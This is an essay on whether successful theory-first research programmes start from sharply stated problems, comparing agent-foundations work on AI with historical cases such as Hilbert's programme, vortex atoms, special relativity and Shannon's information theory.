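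A solved problem isn't necessarily an important one. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's system Aletheia on 700 open problems from a collection of Paul Erdős's questions, and it solved four of them on its own. Most of its solutions were quite elementary, although the problems had been open for decades. One problem from 1980 was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

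Machines can also answer a question that differs slightly from the one people meant to ask. Levine imagines an AI tool that returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Two versions of the no-coincidence conjecture left room for this. An AI system given ARC's early version, about circuits that always output 1, could return a verifier that just tries a few random inputs. Given the printed conjecture about tanh networks, it could return a refutation based on the 37% that avoid the bad output by luck. Either answer could be correct, and a proof checker would accept it. People would notice that it misses the point only because ARC has also explained in ordinary language what it wants to know.

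A formal statement can fail to capture the question it was meant to express. Experts ruled this out for the Riemann hypothesis by checking its formal statement, but nobody can do the same for corrigibility while its formal versions conflict.

People who work on agent foundations have found AI much less helpful with concepts than with calculations. Some of them reported in 2026 that language models served mainly as a better search engine for known facts, and occasionally combined a few of these into a proof. On anything new, the models almost always produced relevant-sounding nonsense. Anthropic's Claude Code had greatly sped up the researchers' programming even before Fable. When asked whether newer models were any better at new theory, they were still testing them, so their verdict was mostly about older models and may already be out of date.

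Resolution, a large new nonprofit for alignment research, is betting that theory and automation will help each other. AI systems can produce far more ideas and experiments than people have time to judge, so people need good filters. Proofs and experiments are both filters, and a false result is less likely to get past both. Resolution's founders write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. The argument works well for claims already stated exactly. But the founders also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

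Resolution has also taken on several people from the MIRI tradition. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as teammates, so two of the programme's main authors work at an institution again. Their first projects are about what concepts are, about trust and legitimacy, and about better foundations for game theory. Gillen joined partly to speed up the research with AI, but doesn't know how much it will help. He also wants the team to stay curious, because otherwise it could easily drift away from the deep confusions. The temptation to drift will be strong in an organisation built around automation, because the quickest results are likely to come from questions that somebody has already made exact.

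## Do successful theory-first programmes start from sharp problems?

Some start from sharp problems, but others began with vague ones, and several programmes with sharp goals have failed. The table sorts nine cases by how clearly people had stated the problem when work began and whether the programme did what its founders wanted. By-products don't count as success, however useful.

| | Achieved its main aim | Did not achieve it |
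|---|---|---|
| Fairly sharp at the start | The Entscheidungsproblem; special relativity | Hilbert's programme; vortex atoms |
| Vague or confused at the start | Electromagnetic theory; information theory; logical uncertainty (in part) | Mathematical chemistry by analogy; general systems theory |

The table can't show that sharp starts succeed more often, because anyone looking for an example to put in each of the four cells will find one. At most it shows that a sharp start is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Even that depends on whether the cases are in the right cells, and some are hard to place.

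### Hilbert's programme

In 1921 Hilbert proposed to settle whether mathematicians may reason freely about infinite collections. As Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, mathematicians would first write their subject down in formal systems of axioms, then prove by "finitary" reasoning alone that these systems never lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Finitary reasoning is elementary reasoning about strings of symbols that never treats an infinite collection as complete.

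Hilbert's group had a method for proving that no derivation could end in 0 = 1. They supposed that there was one, and that it used an expression standing for "a number with property A, if there is one". They first replaced the expression with 0 throughout. The axiom for such expressions then became the claim that if some particular number $t$ has property A, so does 0, which can be checked by arithmetic. If the claim was false, $t$ had the property and 0 didn't, so they replaced the expression with $t$ instead. Either way, the derivation now started from true statements about particular numbers. Valid steps can't lead from those to 0 = 1, so the derivation could not exist.

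The method works well for one expression but becomes extremely complicated when one expression contains another. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that his collaborators had dealt with whole-number arithmetic and only one elementary theorem was missing for the real numbers. Two years later Gödel announced his incompleteness theorems, which he had found while he was himself trying to prove the consistency of the theory of real numbers. Von Neumann then found a counterexample to the method Hilbert had relied on.

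Like the Entscheidungsproblem, the goal was sharp except for one important undefined word, in this case "finitary". Hilbert gave only examples of what it covered. In 1931 von Neumann was certain that every finitary argument could be carried out inside the formal systems in question, which would make the programme impossible. Gödel and Bernays thought this was not yet settled. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as finitary. According to Zach, William Tait's widely accepted analysis identifies finitary reasoning with primitive recursive reasoning, Georg Kreisel allowed more, and Charles Parsons allows less, excluding even exponentiation.

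Most logicians nevertheless agree that the programme failed, though *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) adds that it was extremely fruitful. It produced proof theory and the first treatment of first-order logic as a system in its own right. Work on the Entscheidungsproblem was also part of it, so whether this history counts as a failure or a success depends partly on how much one includes in the programme.

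### Vortex atoms

The vortex atom theory grew out of a theorem that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved in 1858. He showed that a whirling tube of fluid in a frictionless liquid can never be created or destroyed, and that it must close into a ring or end at the liquid's boundary. In January 1867 the Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, watched his friend Peter Guthrie Tait produce smoke rings, and quickly concluded that atoms might be rings of this kind in a perfect fluid that fills all space. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, describes the idea's appeal. The rings would be permanent, as atoms seemed to be. Knotted and linked rings would account for the different elements, and their vibrations would produce each element's characteristic colours of light. Thomson thought a sodium atom might be two linked rings, because sodium's yellow light has two nearly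 equal wavelengths.

The vortex theory of atoms was exact. James Clerk Maxwell praised it in 1875 because its supporters couldn't invent a new force whenever they met a new fact. Once a vortex is moving, the laws of the fluid determine everything it does, so the remaining work was mathematical. Outsiders could contribute, and more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, mostly trained at Cambridge, did.

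They also agreed on a test, whether the rings behaved like real atoms, but hardly anyone could apply it. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. This difficulty protected the theory. In 1895 William Hicks, one of its last defenders, said that nobody could test it properly until the mathematics had advanced. The American physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the theory ought to be true even if it wasn't.

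Thomson gave up the vortex theory of atoms in about 1887, because he had come to believe that the rings were unstable and he couldn't use them to explain gravity or magnetism. Tait had meanwhile started to classify knots because of a puzzle about the theory. Only complicated knots seemed able to vibrate in enough ways to explain the observed light, and he wanted to know why there weren't simpler atoms too. By 1884 he was publishing on knots without mentioning atoms, and his classification helped to found the mathematical theory of knots.

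### Einstein's magnet and Einstein's clocks

Commenters on *We are confused about agency* disagreed about whether Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity started from a sharp problem or an open confusion. Ngo thought that physicists before Einstein would have been right to say they were confused about space and time. Wyeth replied that Einstein seems to have started from a specific problem with the existing theory, the behaviour of the speed of light. Another commenter answered that Einstein's thought experiments about synchronising clocks look very much like metaphysical reasoning from first principles.

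The historical evidence favours Wyeth, although the problem was slightly different. Norton (2004), in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, traces special relativity to a magnet with a loop of wire around it. Physicists of the time believed that light and electromagnetic fields needed a medium, the ether, and that an object could be at rest in it or moving through it. If the magnet and the wire are both at rest in the ether, no current flows. If they move through it together, Maxwell's theory predicts that the moving magnet creates an electric field that pushes charges along the wire, while the wire's motion through the magnetic field pushes them the other way. The two effects cancel exactly, so again no current flows.

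Einstein later recalled that he found it "unbearable" to treat these as two different cases when no one could observe any difference between them. He wanted a theory in which only relative motion mattered. He spent years on this and for a while tried a theory in which light travels faster if its source is moving towards the observer. He thought of the new idea about simultaneity only five or six weeks before he finished the paper.

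The idea is easy to state with a platform of length $L$ that moves to the right at speed $v$. A lamp flashes at each end, and the two flashes reach an observer in the middle of the platform together. That observer concludes that the lamps flashed at the same time. Someone who sees the platform moving disagrees. For them, the flash from the rear has to catch up with the observer, while the observer is moving to meet the flash from the front. If light travels at the same speed $c$ for everyone, the rear lamp must have flashed earlier by

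$$\frac{L/2}{c-v} - \frac{L/2}{c+v} = \frac{Lv}{c^2 - v^2}.$$

The difference is about a ten-thousandth of a second for a platform 300,000 kilometres long moving at 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already used almost the same quantity in 1895. He called the shifted time "local time" and used it to show that Maxwell's theory agreed with many experiments that had failed to detect motion through the ether. But he treated it as a device for calculation and drew no conclusion about time itself. He thus made great progress on the sharp problem without noticing the confusion behind it.

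Norton argues that thinking about clocks could not have produced special relativity on its own. Without the strange behaviour of light, which physicists had learned about from electrodynamics, a careful analysis of clocks and light signals would have confirmed Newton's picture. Weinstein (2025), in *From Drag to Invariance*, likewise stresses the influence of a series of experiments whose results were hard to explain, including attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

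The other side does have a point. In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein attributed the difficulties to too little attention to how measuring rods and clocks relate to electromagnetic processes. He was diagnosing a confusion, but only after he had resolved it. There is also little evidence from before 1905. Norton notes that Einstein mentioned a "capital paper" on moving bodies in 1901, but the story of the magnet comes mostly from later recollections. Stachel, in *How Did Einstein Discover Special Relativity?*, calls the question puzzling, though "not beyond all conjecture".

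Einstein most likely started with a fairly sharp problem and discovered at the end that it contained a confusion. If so, the case counts against the idea that people must list their confusions before they can resolve them, and also against the idea that a sharp problem makes conceptual work unnecessary.

### Faraday and Shannon

Electromagnetic theory, which MIRI cites as a precedent for deconfusion, started from a vague idea and succeeded. Michael Faraday pictured magnets and charges as surrounded by lines of force but gave no equations for them.

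Faraday's work is a poor example of theory-first research because many of the questions he took to his laboratory were sharp, such as whether a magnet could produce an electric current, which he answered in 1831. Maxwell also thought Faraday's ideas were less vague than they looked. In the preface to his 1873 treatise on electricity and magnetism, he wrote that Faraday's way of thinking was mathematical, though not expressed in the usual symbols.

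MIRI's other example is Archimedes, who solved problems that now belong to calculus about two thousand years before anyone had a general theory of it. This is good evidence that useful intuitions can come long before the formal theory, but the length of the gap makes the example less encouraging for anyone who needs the theory soon.

It is harder to say whether Claude Shannon's theory of information started from a sharp problem or a confusion. Alex and Elizabeth, two researchers who discuss how fields acquire a shared framework, treat it as a case of resolved confusion. One of them says that everyone read Shannon's 1948 paper and was immediately deconfused about information. But the paper begins with a fairly definite engineering problem, how to reproduce at one place a message chosen at another, and Shannon explicitly set aside what messages mean.

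His measure of information also had a practical test. If the possible symbols have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, each symbol carries on average

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits per toss, so one can record a long run of 1,000 tosses in roughly 470 binary digits on average, and no method can do much better. An engineer can check this without sharing any of Shannon's intuitions about information.

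But the 1948 paper states the problem as Shannon saw it once he had solved it. In a 1939 letter to the engineer Vannevar Bush, he had described a much looser project, which was to analyse, off and on, the general properties of systems that transmit intelligence, from the telegraph to television. Going by the letter, he started with a direction more than a question, though he could draw on a well-developed field of engineering. Someone who relied on the paper alone would probably put the case in the other row.

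### Vague programmes that came to little

Tait's knots led to an attempt to do chemistry by mathematical analogy. He tried to match the chemical elements to a classification of knots and links, and the mathematicians Arthur Cayley, James Sylvester and William Clifford looked for similar help from graphs and algebra. Kragh describes these efforts as short-lived, and says they established no substantial connection between pure mathematics and chemistry. They explored formal resemblances, and a resemblance has no obvious test. (Cayley did extract one exact question, how many different molecules can be made from a given number of carbon atoms and enough hydrogen, and chemists still find that useful.)

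In the 1950s the founders of general systems theory, including the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, hoped to find principles that would apply to every kind of system, including cells, machines and societies. In 1962 Herbert Simon called the goal laudable but doubted that such different systems would have any important properties in common. The founders had no agreed way to tell whether they had found such principles.

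This makes the failure of general systems theory hard to document. Nobody can give a date for it, whereas in September 1930 Gödel announced the result that blocked Hilbert's programme. The society the theory's founders set up outlived them, and some of their vocabulary passed into other fields, so a sympathetic historian could reasonably call the theory a modest success.

### Forgotten failures and tidied successes

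People mostly remember programmes that worked. One of the most famous physicists in Britain backed the vortex atom, and it occupied researchers for about thirty years. It was then "soon effectively forgotten", as Kragh put it in 2002, when no historian had yet covered most of it. Programmes with less famous founders must have disappeared more completely.

Hindsight can also make a successful programme's starting point seem more or less sharp than it was. It seems sharper when later writers state the problem in terms that came from the solution. For example, textbooks credit Turing with the halting problem, which he never stated. Maxwell's theory also looks tidier now than it did in 1865, when it had twenty equations. Oliver Heaviside produced the familiar short form about twenty years later.

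In other cases, people later credit a flash of conceptual insight for a result that took years of work on a definite problem. Norton (2016), in *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, blames this partly on people's wish to find a simple trick behind Einstein's achievements and partly on Einstein's talent for telling the story simply.

An invented example shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose 100 programmes start from sharp problems and 100 from confused ones, and 20 of each succeed, so that sharpness makes no difference. People remember all the successes, but only a quarter of the sharp failures and one in twenty of the confused ones, because a clear refutation makes a better story. Among the remembered programmes, the success rate is then 50% for sharp starts (20 of 40) and 83% for confused ones (20 of 24). Now suppose that later writers describe 15 of the confused successes as if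 they had started from sharp problems. The rates become 64% for sharp starts (35 of 55) and 56% for confused ones (5 of 9). Depending on the size of the two effects, the same history can make either kind of start look more successful.

The outsider who doubted that agency would turn out to be as neat as computation also raised the selection effect, in an August 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*. The outsider argued that elegant mathematics impresses people because they hear only about the cases that proved useful, and that for every such case, many equally elegant theories turned out to describe nothing. The outsider also complained that people who admire Einstein's confidence in his equations give one memorable story far too much weight.

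The commenter aysja defended the theorists by listing successes, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. Aysja pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that base rates don't measure how valuable the successes were. If these few ideas account for a large share of all scientific progress, the approach may be worth pursuing even though it usually fails.

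This is a sound reply to someone who rejects theory-first research because most of it fails. If one programme in a hundred succeeds and a success is worth a thousand times what a programme costs, the average return is ten times the cost. But nobody knows either number, and estimating the success rate requires counting forgotten failures. The reply also doesn't help in choosing which theoretical programme to support, since the valuable successes include some that started from sharp problems and some that started from confusion.

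The critic answered that the ideas on the list succeeded only because scientists went on to test them, and that the purpose of experiments is to discard failed ideas. This is fair for relativity but less convincing for Turing machines, where the important checks were proofs and the scrutiny of a sceptical Gödel. In these cases, someone other than the inventor could have found the idea inadequate.

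### Does it help if a programme gets sharper?

Becoming sharper over time seems a better sign of a programme's success than starting from a sharp problem, and several successful programmes did become sharper. Einstein went from an uneasy feeling about the ether to two exact postulates. Maxwell supplied the equations that Faraday lacked. Work on logical uncertainty began with a list of desired properties and ended with a criterion that a program can provably meet.

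The vortex atom theory, by contrast, lost the feature Maxwell had admired, that nobody could adjust it to fit the facts. Hicks wondered how atoms made of such a thin fluid could form dense matter, and from 1883 he allowed rings with hollow cores or cores of a different density. These could vibrate in so many ways that they could reproduce almost any pattern of light. By 1898 J. J. Thomson, who had won a prize for his work on vortex rings, was defending the theory on the grounds that he knew of nothing it was "manifestly incapable" of explaining.

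Papers on vortex motion continued to become more general and more rigorous, but few of them mentioned anything that could be measured in a laboratory. Someone who judged the programme by its theorems would have thought it was thriving. Sharper questions are therefore a good sign only if they still address the original worry.

Hilbert's programme suggests a further limit, because it became much sharper during the 1920s and stayed close to its original purpose but still failed. Exact formal systems allowed Gödel to prove that the goal was out of reach. Growing sharpness therefore makes researchers more likely to find out whether they are right, without making them more likely to be right. This is still very valuable to a funder or a young researcher, since a programme that fails in ten years uses less time and money than one that fades over fifty.

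These conclusions rest on nine cases, and the cases are not independent. The Entscheidungsproblem belonged to Hilbert's programme, Tait's chemistry grew out of the vortex atom, and special relativity grew out of Maxwell's theory. Most of the cases also come from mathematics and physics, where exact statements are unusually easy to find. It is therefore reasonable to hope for a sharp problem at the start, but on this evidence it would be a mistake to reject a young programme merely for lacking one. It would be more reasonable to lose patience with a programme whose researchers, after many years, still can't name a result that would count against it.
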